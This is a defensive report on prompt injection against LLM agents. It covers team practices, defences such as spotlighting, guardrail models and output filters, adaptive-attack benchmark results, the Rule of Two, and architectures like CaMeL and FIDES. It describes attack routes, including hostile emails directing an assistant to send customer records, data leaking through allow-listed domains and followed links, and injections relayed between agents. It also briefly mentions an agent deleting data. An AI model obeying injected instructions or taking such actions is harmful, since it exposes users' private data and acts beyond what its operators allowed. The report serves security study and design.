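Seven of the 16 people Gao and colleagues interviewed monitored the model's inputs and outputs. Collecting user feedback about failures scored 2.86 out of 4, the lowest of the practices in the survey, and about one in eight respondents never did it. User feedback is a weak way to detect prompt injection, because neither the customer nor the employee is likely to notice a leaked record.

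The product can also change without anyone on the team touching it, because a provider's model update can make an agent with the same code, prompts and tools behave differently. Lyu and colleagues call this "change nothing, change everything." Some of the teams Pan and colleagues studied kept old models running beside new ones because an upgrade would have broken their agents. Both groups discuss this mainly as a reliability problem, but it also affects security. If the email assistant resisted 1,000 hostile emails in March and the provider changed the model in April, the team needs to run the test again.

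One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees said that running the full set of tests after every code change would cost too much. Teams saved money by testing representative samples, using smaller models or running the expensive tests only at certain stages. For security, a representative sample has to include hostile inputs as well as ordinary ones.

Code review has become harder too, because agents now write much of the code. An interviewee who used to see a few hundred new lines a week was now seeing 10,000 or 20,000 and said, "People have started to give up". The limit on `look_up_customer` is a few lines of ordinary code. If an agent removes it while tidying the program, the assistant will still answer every normal request correctly, so a team that no longer reads its code may not notice until someone attacks.

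### Who is responsible?

For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product roles. The product managers saw themselves as upholding standards that senior leaders had set, whereas engineers and ethics specialists have tended to see them as the people who decide whether a product goes ahead. Some product managers, usually in larger companies, assumed that another team had already dealt with responsible use; one said, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this".

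In the survey, 76.57% of product managers named a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" looks like as a challenge, while 46.2% named the next most common challenge, a shortage of resources or tools. The question covered responsible use of generative AI in general, including bias and transparency, so the 76.57% figure doesn't measure confusion about security specifically. The survey also reports that 27.39% faced none of the listed challenges. That share and the 76.57% add up to almost 104%, so either at least a dozen people ticked both answers or one of the figures is wrong.

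Only 14.2% of respondents reported adversarial testing or red teaming, the least common of the eight practices listed. About half described themselves as product managers, and nearly a quarter worked in product marketing. People could also qualify for the study just by using generative AI at work, and someone who drafts advertisements with a chatbot has little reason to red-team it. The figure therefore doesn't measure the share of LLM products that were tested this way before release.

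Smith and colleagues also found that adversarial testing was much more common where the company had a policy on generative AI. The odds of testing were 14.44 times as high, after they allowed for company size and industry. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this doesn't mean that people were 14 times as likely to test. If 5% tested without a policy, the ratio would imply about 43% with one:

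$$\frac{0.05}{0.95} \times 14.44 \approx 0.76, \qquad \frac{0.76}{1 + 0.76} \approx 0.43$$

Even that would be a large difference, but the estimate is rough because only about 43 people in the whole survey reported such tests. The policy also may not be the cause, since a company that already employs security specialists is more likely both to write a policy and to test its products.

Incentives discourage security work. One product manager said that promotions depend on shipping products, and 37% of survey respondents named a lack of incentives as an obstacle to responsible use. A developer who spends two weeks testing attacks on an email assistant may delay its launch and produce only a list of problems.

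Security staff appear less often in this research than product managers and developers. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) provides one of the closer views of them, because six of its 15 interviewees in Ireland and the UK worked in IT infrastructure or cybersecurity. Ten interviewees described departments that worked in isolation, ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility, and ten said they had to trust third parties' compliance blindly. Thirteen saw a rush to adopt AI without proper attention to risk. The interviews covered trustworthy AI in general, but the complaints fit the reliance on model suppliers that Gao and colleagues found.

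These accounts suggest a rough division of work. Product teams choose the model, the prompt and usually the tools. Security, legal and compliance staff set rules in advance, such as which software libraries a team may use, or review the product when asked. One of Gao and colleagues' interviewees regularly consulted the legal and compliance teams about customer data and stopped whenever they said no. Another worked at a company with no AI safety specialist to ask. None of these studies measures how common this division is.

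Under this arrangement, an important decision can go unmade because no department is responsible for it. A product manager may want the email assistant to send replies because customers expect quick answers, and a developer may connect `send_email` because the product manager asked. A security reviewer may later check the login system and encryption without asking whether the assistant needs to send mail unsupervised.

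One product manager in Smith and colleagues' study described a system that product managers at their company use to request data. It records where the data came from and which licence terms apply. Once someone approves a request, its number goes into the product's record, so security or compliance staff can look it up later. A company could keep similar records for a model's tools, including who asked for `send_email`, what the assistant needs it for and who approved it.

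## How well do prompts, filters and model training stop attacks?

Even after someone has approved `send_email`, the team has to keep strangers from using it through the model. The usual measures are meant to stop the model from following instructions in a hostile email. The best current models resist nearly all the attacks in older benchmarks. But researchers who can try many times and adjust their wording have beaten almost every measure that relies on a model to recognise an attack.

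### What each measure does with the invoice email

The easiest measure is for the developer to add a warning to the instructions, for example that the assistant must never act on requests it finds inside emails. But nothing forces the model to give that warning more weight than the request in the invoice email.

The developer can also mark untrusted text, a technique researchers call spotlighting. The application's code puts markers around each email, and the developer instructs the model to treat everything between them as data. A related technique, sandwiching, repeats the employee's request after the email so that the model reads it last. Neither technique guarantees that data won't be treated as instructions, as a parameterised query does.

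A guardrail model reads the email before the assistant does and classifies it as safe or hostile. If it flags the invoice email, the code leaves that email out of the context. Another guardrail can check the reply before it goes out. An attacker now has to fool two or three models instead of one, but each is still a model reading text that the attacker wrote.

A fixed-rule output filter is ordinary code that searches the reply for forbidden strings. If the developer's instructions contain a password for the order system, the filter can block any reply containing that password, whatever an email says. This only works for strings that never belong in a legitimate reply, so it can't protect customers' addresses, which some legitimate replies include.

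Training is mostly up to the model's maker, since the company rents its model. The maker trains the model on many examples in which the data contains a planted instruction, so that it learns to answer the original request anyway. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, used such examples to train five artificial tokens while leaving the model itself unchanged. A developer can put these tokens in front of the input when security matters and leave them out otherwise. On their largest benchmark, hand-written attacks succeeded only 0.24% of the time with the tokens, averaged over four small open models. In another test, a computer optimised the attack text with full access to the model, and attacks succeeded 48.8% of the time, down from 95.2% without the tokens. A stranger can't run that optimisation directly on a model whose weights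 are private, but the gap shows how much a result can depend on the attacker.

### Fixed and adaptive tests

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark from 2024, gives an agent ordinary tasks and tools and places hostile instructions in one tool's output. It then checks whether the agent carried out those instructions.

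The measured success rate also depends on how the results are judged. *INFUSE* (2026), a newer benchmark, has an average success rate of 19.6% when a language model judges the results and 15.4% with a simpler rule.

A bigger choice is whether the attacks are fixed or adaptive. In a fixed test, someone wrote the hostile text before the test began, often for older models. In an adaptive test, the attacker tries a text, sees how the application responds, keeps what came closest and revises it. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) ran both kinds on agents that use a web browser, with 1,024 tasks and up to 64 attempts at each. Here are the success rates for four of the seven models:

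| Model | Original attack | After up to 64 attempts | After adaptation, attacks that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |

A team that looked only at the first column would wrongly rank GPT-5.5 and Haiku 4.5 above Sonnet 5. The last column matters most for the email assistant, because sending an email has an effect beyond the agent's answer. The other attacks change only that answer, for example by making the agent summarise a complaint as praise.

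### From one attempt to a hundred

Suppose each hostile email has a 1% chance of fooling the assistant, and that the attempts are independent, so the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that all of 100 emails fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times. The chance that at least one works is therefore

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

An assistant that stops 99% of attacks will probably let at least one through if a stranger sends it 100 malicious emails, which is easy to do in a morning.

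In practice the attempts are rarely independent, so the true figure can be lower or higher than 63%. If the 1% is an average over 100 tasks, and the attack always works on one of them and never on the other 99, then 100 attempts at a randomly chosen task still have only a 1% chance of succeeding at least once. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than 63%.

Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 show the first effect. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards. If the attempts had been independent, the chance of at least one success would have reached 98% by the 20th attempt. But it was only 78.6% by the 200th, so some scenarios must have been far harder to attack than others.

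The same problem affects layers of defence. If a guardrail misses 10% of attacks and the model follows 10%, 1% will get through only if the two fail independently. In *BrowseSafe++*, attacks on 284 tasks succeeded against all seven models, although the attacker worked on each model separately. Sonnet 5, the most resistant model, failed on about 314 tasks, and every other model also failed on roughly nine in ten of those. Adding a second model would therefore probably give less protection than multiplying the failure rates suggests.

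### Twelve defences and a determined attacker

The best-known adaptive tests are in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). A team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection. In the original evaluations, attacks had success rates near zero against most of these defences. For each defence, the team chose the attack it thought most likely to work and gave it plenty of computing power.

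| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filter models | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90%, except PIGuard at 71% |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel; 76% for MELON, or 95% if the attacker knew its design |

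Hidden checks are tests that the attacker isn't supposed to know about, such as repeating the task with a different request and comparing the tool calls. Spotlighting and sandwiching let through as little as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign reported 2%.

The team also held a contest with more than 500 human attackers. On a subset of the scenarios, people succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because a success by any one of them counted as a success for the whole group.

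I would be wrong to read these numbers as the odds facing an ordinary product.

The automated attack on the filter models had access to each filter's verdict and confidence score, which a stranger emailing a support desk normally wouldn't have. Nasr and colleagues also warn that the figures aren't comparable across defences, because they tested each defence on its original benchmark. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) used different attackers and a small open model, and reported attack success rates of up to 50% against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign. Each result is a minimum, because a better attacker might have succeeded more often.

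Some prompt techniques help less with newer models. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), spotlighting lowered the success rate of attacks on DeepSeek V3.1 from 23.2% to 22.1%, and on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 11.1% to 8.1%. It made no difference for Kimi K2.5. The choice of model affected attack success more than spotlighting did. But spotlighting didn't reduce the models' success on ordinary tasks, so a team loses little by using it.

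### The output filter that never leaked

One defence did hold in a later test, reported in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put three secrets, such as a database access ID, into a chatbot's instructions and had another model try to extract them. The attacker sent ten messages per round, for up to 500 rounds, and learned from the replies. It made more than 20,000 attacks across nine configurations. The table shows when the severity score for each defence reached 0.9 out of 1, which roughly means all three secrets had leaked.

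| Defence | Round of the serious leak |
|---|---|
| Input screening by fixed patterns and a model | 39 |
| Warnings in the instructions | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Instructions ranked by priority | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the user's text | 277 |
| Output filter in application code | None in 500 rounds |
| All of these combined | None in 500 rounds |

The undefended chatbot had already leaked everything in a shorter test. With the other defences that failed, the attacker got almost nothing for many rounds and then nearly everything in a single round. When security rules were placed before and after the user's text, the chatbot had leaked only a fragment after 25 rounds, so a team that stopped testing then would have thought this defence nearly perfect.

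Deep and colleagues then ran the output filter, alone and in combination, three times each, and report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. (Six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000, so the 15,000 may be the figure for each configuration.)

The result is weaker than it looks because the filter and the scoring checked for almost the same thing. The filter blocked replies that contained pieces of the chatbot's instructions, and the scoring counted a leak if a reply contained a secret, the chatbot's name or a long phrase from those instructions. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both would miss a secret that the model had paraphrased or encoded. The test therefore shows that the filter's code worked reliably, but it does not rule out that secrets got out in other forms.

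The combined defences without the output filter also did better than the paper's summary suggests. They leaked something in 23 of 5,000 attacks, with a worst score of 0.10. Each complete secret adds 0.30 to the score, so none of those replies contained a whole secret word for word. Deep and colleagues describe this as limiting the severity of leaks. If only the password matters, the defences succeeded, at least in that one run.

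Six of the seven researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems, and the paper recommends the company's tools several times. But developers can follow the paper's central advice without buying them. They can write an output filter in an afternoon or, better, keep passwords out of the instructions altogether, which the paper also recommends.

The experiment tested only whether secrets leaked in a chat, not harmful actions or hostile text in retrieved documents. A list of forbidden strings also wouldn't stop the invoice email, because it targets ordinary business data.

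### False alarms and delay

A filter that blocked every email would reduce the attack success rate to zero, so a test also has to measure how many legitimate requests a defence refuses and how much time it adds.

*Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (Maiorano, 2026) measured how well prompts, filters and model training stop attacks on a programming tutor, where the usual attacker is a student who wants the full solution. The test used 369 attacks and 111 legitimate questions.

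| Defence | Attacks that got through | Legitimate questions blocked | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maiorano's own filters | 46.34% | 0% | 2.5 milliseconds |
| Prompt Guard | 38.48% | 3.60% | Not compared here |
| NeMo Guardrails | 0% | 16.22% | About 1.5 seconds |

Maiorano preferred letting attacks through to turning away students with honest questions. That is reasonable for a tutor, because a successful attack gives someone the answer to an exercise. A company whose assistant can send out customer records would probably choose differently.

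False alarms matter even more when attacks are rare. Suppose the email assistant receives 10,000 emails, one of them hostile. A filter that wrongly blocks 3.6% of legitimate mail would hold back about 360 harmless emails. At 16.22%, it would hold back about 1,620. Employees who have to release that many emails may soon start approving them without reading them.

These rates may not carry over to email, because a model helped write the questions and every attack was a single message typed by the user. Zero false alarms in 111 questions is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 3%. The attacks were fixed, so NeMo's perfect score doesn't show how it would do against a student who keeps rephrasing.

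### What the makers of current models report

AI companies publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. Several now include prompt injection, and the results have improved quickly.

| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% |
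| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Recent Gemini models | Attacks replayed from Gray Swan's public contest | Under 1% |

The figures for Opus 5 come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which also reports that the previous model, Opus 4.8, scored 5.5% on the Gray Swan test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, shows that it does about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's results, GPT-5.6 had few failures against attacks made directly through the chat but more against those that came through tools and outside content.

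A team can't use these numbers to rank the companies, because the tests differ in the task, the number of attempts, the attacks and whether the maker's extra safeguards were on. Even the two Gray Swan results may not be comparable, since one allows 15 attempts and the other replays attacks that people wrote in a contest. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe that contest, which involved staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes. The results for Opus 4.6 show how much the setting alone can matter. The same model also didn't reveal its secret in 6,000 public attempts in Irarrázaval's email experiment.

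If no attack succeeds in 129 test scenarios, the true success rate for similar scenarios could still be around 2%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a related point about its alignment tests: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

The most useful recent comparison is *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), in which a Google DeepMind team asked whether the low scores meant that the problem was solved. The team built 100 scenarios in which a tool result contains an instruction unrelated to the user's task. Sixteen cooperating agents then worked to improve the instruction's wording, with at most 320 attempts per scenario. The agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker tested.

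| Defending model | Scenarios resisted after 150 attempts | After all 320 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

One model in a family that scores under 1% on replayed human attacks fails in 34% of scenarios against a persistent automated attacker. The other models in the table do much worse. Argon failed in 13% of scenarios after 150 attempts, which at a steady rate would have become about 26% after 320. The actual figure of 34% suggests that the attacking agents were learning, though with only 100 scenarios the difference could be chance.

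Kurakin and colleagues planted harmless instructions, such as recording someone's pulse while the user is booking a tutoring session. They wanted to measure whether a model ignores instructions from the wrong source, separately from whether it recognises danger. Argon might well refuse more often if the instruction were plainly malicious. But for an email assistant, an instruction to send an email looks as harmless as one to record a pulse. The team also turned off Google's defences outside the model, so a complete Google product should do better than the results in the table.

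### Do partial defences raise an attacker's costs?

Many defenders accept that some attacks will succeed and try to make them harder to carry out. Google DeepMind (2025) states that no model is completely immune and that it aims to make attacks "much harder, costlier, and more complex". Nasr and colleagues bypassed every filter they tested, but still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

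Good evidence supports this view. When Kurakin and colleagues used weaker Gemini models as attackers, Argon resisted all 100 scenarios for 150 attempts. In Deep and colleagues' experiment, the best prompt defence took about 2,770 messages to defeat, compared with 490 for simple warnings. A stranger who sends thousands of odd emails to one support desk gives the company many chances to notice. Google keeps updating the defences in its email and office products using what its own testers and outside researchers find, so an attack that works today may not work next month.

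However, attacks can cost very little. Suppose a hostile email costs one cent to write and send, and better defences cut its chance of success from 20% to 0.2%. The attacker now needs about 500 emails per success instead of five, which raises the cost from five cents to $5. That would hardly discourage someone who expects to sell a customer list for $100. The attacker could also send one email to each of 500 companies with similar assistants, which would be much harder to notice than 500 emails to one company.

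Attackers can also practise in private, since anyone can rent the same model, build a rough copy of the assistant and send it thousands of emails before trying the real one. The copy won't match the company's instructions exactly, so some attacks that work on it will fail on the real assistant. Skilled attacks are also getting easier, because attackers can use better models too. Argon's resistance dropped from 100% to 87% when the attacker changed from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Argon itself.

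Partial defences are therefore worth having, particularly the cheap ones, but how much they help depends on what a successful attack can achieve. A success rate of 0.2% may be too high if an attacker can use the invoice email to obtain ten customers' records, while 5% may be tolerable if the email can only produce a silly reply to its sender. The team can limit what an attack achieves with controls outside the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found that an adaptive attack on one such control did no better than a fixed attack.

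## What is gained by limiting what a fooled model can reach?

Developers who put controls outside the model assume that some attacks will fool it, so they design the surrounding software to keep the damage small. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) states a strict version of this principle: once an agent has read untrusted content, that content must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

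Limiting what a fooled model can reach also reduces excessive agency, which rose from sixth to third in OWASP's latest ranking, but it means the assistant can do less for honest users too.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned that an attacker can steal data from an agent that has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. The email assistant meets all three conditions, because it reads customer records and strangers' emails and can send mail. Removing `send_email` may not be enough, since loading an image or offering a link can also carry data out, as in EchoLeak.

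Removing any one of the abilities prevents this kind of theft. Willison considers outward communication generally the easiest to remove, and vendors have usually fixed reported attacks by removing it. An assistant is still useful if it only shows summaries to an employee, but a support assistant has to read customers' mail to be of any use.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

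- **A:** it can process untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, either by a person or by another reliable check. Property C is broader than Willison's outward communication because it includes actions such as deleting files, so the rule covers sabotage as well as theft. Applied to the email assistant, it leaves three choices:

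| Properties kept | Change to the assistant | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | It reads mail only from trusted senders | Help for new customers |
| A and C | It has no customer records or old mail | Answers about particular orders |
| A and B | It drafts replies, and an employee sends them | Automatic replies |

None of these suits a busy support desk well. The limit suggested earlier may suit it better, since it lets the assistant look up only the sender's own record and reply only to the sender. Strictly speaking, the assistant still has all three properties, but the only private data it can reach is data the sender may see anyway. The team has to apply the same limit to `search_inbox`, because other customers' emails are private too. It also has to verify the sender's address, or an attacker could pretend to be Lopez.

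Meta allows an agent to change configuration during a session. For example, it could research a topic on the web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. Any hostile text from the web would still be in its context, but could no longer make it send the company's data anywhere.

### Two properties can be enough

At a conference in June 2026, Ariel Fogel, a Pillar Security researcher and OWASP contributor, called both ideas "helpful heuristics for reducing blast radius" (the harm a single attack can do), but not complete defences (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Fogel said research had already shown attacks working with only two of the properties present.

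Poireault's article doesn't name that research, but examples are easy to construct. An assistant with no private data and no access to internal systems could still send abuse to the public in the company's name. An assistant that reads mail and records but can't act could still leave a complaint out of its summary. The Replit deletion showed that an agent can also do damage without ever reading hostile text.

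Fogel makes a good argument against treating two properties as safe, but Willison and Meta claim less than that. Willison warns about data theft. Meta aims to avoid the most serious consequences of prompt injection and says its rule doesn't cover spam, agents' own mistakes or misinformation in an answer.

Fogel also warned about allow-lists, which are lists of permitted commands or destinations. In some attacks the list made the attacker's job easier, because the commands the attacker needed already had approval. Willison has collected several cases in which permitted destinations let data out:

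| Product | What the product permitted | How data could get out |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce Agentforce (2025) | Images from listed domains | One domain had expired, and researchers registered it |
| Google Antigravity (2025) | Browsing to listed sites | The default list included a site where anyone can record incoming requests |
| Claude Cowork (2026) | Traffic to listed domains, including Anthropic's own | The agent uploaded files to the attacker's Anthropic account |
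| Microsoft Copilot Cowork (2026) | Email to the user's own inbox without approval | The message loaded outside images when the user opened it |

These destinations looked safe because of who owned them or what they were normally used for. A team that writes an allow-list therefore has to check who can read what arrives at each destination. For instance, if the email assistant may write to any address inside the company, one of those addresses might automatically forward mail to an outside contractor.

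The rules are still useful because they direct a team to the routes an attack needs, and closing a route works however the attacker words the email. For example, Anthropic's web-fetching tool for Claude could open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, so an injection couldn't invent an address containing stolen data. But the researcher Ayush Paul noticed that the tool also followed links on pages it had fetched. Paul built a site with a link for each letter, and Claude spelled out the user's name by following the links in turn. Anthropic closed that route by removing the tool's ability to follow links on fetched pages.

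### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that agents that can do almost anything are unlikely to be reliably secure while they depend on current models. They propose six design patterns that a team can combine when building agents with narrower jobs.

The most restrictive design is the *action selector*, in which the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. If a customer writes "where is my parcel?", the model might choose "send a link to the latest order". A hostile message can at most make the model choose a different action from the list. But the developers have to think of every useful action in advance, which removes much of the benefit of using an LLM.

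In *plan then execute*, the model chooses its tool calls before it reads any untrusted content, and the software blocks all others. If an employee asks the assistant to send today's schedule to the boss, the plan is to read the calendar and email one known address. A malicious calendar entry can't add a recipient, though it can change the content of the email. The plan also has to be specific enough. If it lists only "find" and "move", the agent could still find confidential files and move them to a public drive.

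The *map-reduce* pattern gives each document to a separate model that has no dangerous tools and can return only a restricted answer. For example, to collect this month's invoices, each model answers yes or no for one file, and another step gathers the files marked yes. Hostile text in a file can cause that file to be included, but it can't influence the decision about any other file.

In the *dual LLM* pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools but never reads untrusted content. A quarantined model reads that content but has no tools. When the quarantined model extracts an address from an email, the software stores it under a name such as `$VAR1`. The privileged model can then call the email tool with `$VAR1` as the recipient without seeing the address, which ordinary code fills in when it runs the call.

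*Code then execute* extends this separation. The privileged model writes a complete program, including any calls to quarantined models, before the software retrieves any data. The program can contain loops and conditions, so it can handle more varied tasks than a fixed list of steps.

*Context minimisation* defends mainly against hostile users. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to give a huge discount. The model turns the request into a database query, and the software deletes the customer's message from the context. The model then writes the quote using only the query and its results.

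Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply three of the patterns (plan then execute, code then execute and dual LLM) to an email and calendar assistant. They expect little loss of usefulness, because strangers' emails shouldn't normally decide which actions the assistant takes. But under all three patterns, if the user asks for a reply to an attacker's email, the hostile text can still influence the reply, and might get the assistant to hide confidential information in it using invisible characters. To prevent this, the software also has to track where data came from and who may receive it.

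### Tracking data with CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, limits what a fooled model can reach by building on the dual LLM pattern. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that a privileged model turns the user's request into a Python program, and a quarantined model processes untrusted data. A special interpreter runs the program and records where every value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those records against a fixed policy and allows or denies the call. The interpreter is thus a runtime monitor, made of ordinary code outside the model.

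*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft. Every piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label that lists its permitted readers. If the system combines trusted and untrusted data, the result is untrusted. If it combines two confidential texts, only people allowed to read both may read the result.

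Suppose support staff and Lopez may read Lopez's record, and support staff and a stranger may read the stranger's email. A reply based on both has these permitted readers:

$$\{\text{staff}, \text{Lopez}\} \cap \{\text{staff}, \text{stranger}\} = \{\text{staff}\}$$

FIDES would block this reply from going to the stranger, however convincing the email was. It could allow a reply to Lopez based on Lopez's own record and email. FIDES can also require that the decision to call a tool be based only on trusted data. The confidentiality rule alone wouldn't stop an injection from triggering an email, but it would limit what the email could reveal.

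FIDES hides untrusted data in variables so that the planning model can keep working without reading it. Sometimes the plan has to depend on that data, as when an assistant should create a calendar event only if an email requests a meeting. A quarantined model can then read the email and return only a yes or no to the planning model. An attacker may be able to change that answer, but a single bit is too small to carry new instructions.

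Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. An undefended agent carried out 152 injections. FIDES with its policy checks turned off still allowed 21, because the model could choose to open the hidden variables, but with the checks on it allowed none. (AgentDojo itself counted three successes, which the researchers rejected after inspecting them. They didn't count attacks that only changed some text or used actions the policy allowed.)

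The protection depends on correct labels and on what the monitor can observe. The CaMeL paper showed that secrets could leak through indirect signals, such as whether a program stops with an error. A hostile document can still make the model write a misleading summary, because that requires no forbidden tool call.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found another weakness, in systems where one agent gives work to others. They asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contained a hostile instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent and the database agent both handled that text as untrusted, but the coordinating agent then included it in a request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as its user's instruction and sent the email, although all three agents ran CaMeL.

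In a larger test that used only fixed attacks, they succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent ran it separately. None succeeded when agents had to pass untrusted data through a separate channel.

### The email assistant, rebuilt

A team could rebuild the email assistant with code then execute and FIDES-style labels. When an employee asks it to answer Lopez's delivery question, the privileged model writes something like this before the software opens any email:

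```
email  = search_inbox(sender="maria.lopez@example.com", latest=1)
record = look_up_customer(email.sender)
reply  = quarantined_model("Answer the question", email, record)
send_email(to=email.sender, body=reply)
```

The monitor checks the last line before running it. Lopez is allowed to read both the record and the email, so the reply goes out. If the employee instead asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the program contains no call to `send_email`. The invoice email may distort the summary, but it can't get anything sent to "the auditor".

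The rebuilt assistant is less flexible:

| Employee's request | Rebuilt assistant |
|---|---|
| "Do whatever Lopez asks in her email" | Can choose only among actions that the program already contains |
| "Send Lopez's address to the courier" | Refuses unless the courier is a permitted reader of the record |
| "Answer this customer, who is writing from a new address" | Finds no matching record, so it can't discuss the order |
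| "Work out why the search failed and try something else" | Can't, unless the program already includes an alternative |

The team can recover some of this by adding branches. A quarantined model could classify Lopez's email as a delivery question, a complaint or a refund request, and the program could handle each differently. An attacker might manipulate the classification, so every branch has to be acceptable even if they choose it, which probably rules out an automatic refund.

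### How much useful work is lost?

Researchers have measured the loss on several sets of ordinary tasks. The CaMeL figure for AgentDojo in the table below comes from *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, which compares published defences. Peters-Gill and colleagues used AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks that a coordinating agent divides among four other agents.

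| Control | Tasks | Model | Fewer tasks completed, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, under attack | o3 | 7 |
| FIDES | AgentDojo, office work | GPT-4o | 16 |
| FIDES | AgentDojo, Slack | GPT-4o | 46 |
| CaMeL | AssetOpsBench | Average of five models | 21.6 |
| CaMeL | AssetOpsBench | Average of Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 | 13.4 |

For tasks that an agent can plan in advance, 13.4 points is probably the best estimate, because it comes from the most recent models and stronger models seem to handle the restrictions better. But it rests on 112 tasks, and one of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also worked on CaMeL. The team also had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance, because the planning model writes code for results it can't see. In its original test, CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens as an ordinary agent, which raises running costs.

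Tasks that can't be planned in advance are a bigger problem. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) notes that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan partway through. It introduces 60 tasks that all require this and that contain helpful instructions from third parties, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. CaMeL and other defences that rely on an initial plan completed far fewer of these tasks. An updated version of *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a competing defence, reports that CaMeL completed none.

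Agents that write free-form shell commands are also difficult to restrict, because a rule covering every possible command is much harder to write than one about who may receive an email. *INFUSE* adapted Progent, a monitor that checks tool calls against rules, to one such agent. On three of four models, the monitor lowered the share of tasks completed by 64% to 75%. A CaMeL-style control reduced task completion less but barely changed the attack success rate. Both controls were the researchers' own adaptations, so the original systems may do better.

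*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026), a position paper led by NVIDIA, concludes that general-purpose agents have to be able to revise their plans and permissions, since even a missing software library can break a fixed plan. The paper accepts that a model will sometimes have to judge whether a revision is safe, but would show it only a short, structured description of the change and no raw web pages or emails. This gives an attacker less room to influence the judgement, though relying on a model's judgement at all brings back some of the uncertainty that fixed rules avoid.

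The usual comparison may also exaggerate the cost. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that an unprotected agent shouldn't get credit for acting alone when a careful company would make it ask permission first. They counted the tasks that agents running on o3-mini could finish without any human approval:

| Agent | Tasks finished with no approvals |
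|---|---|
| Basic agent that asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| FIDES, which asks only when a call breaks the policy | 50.1% |
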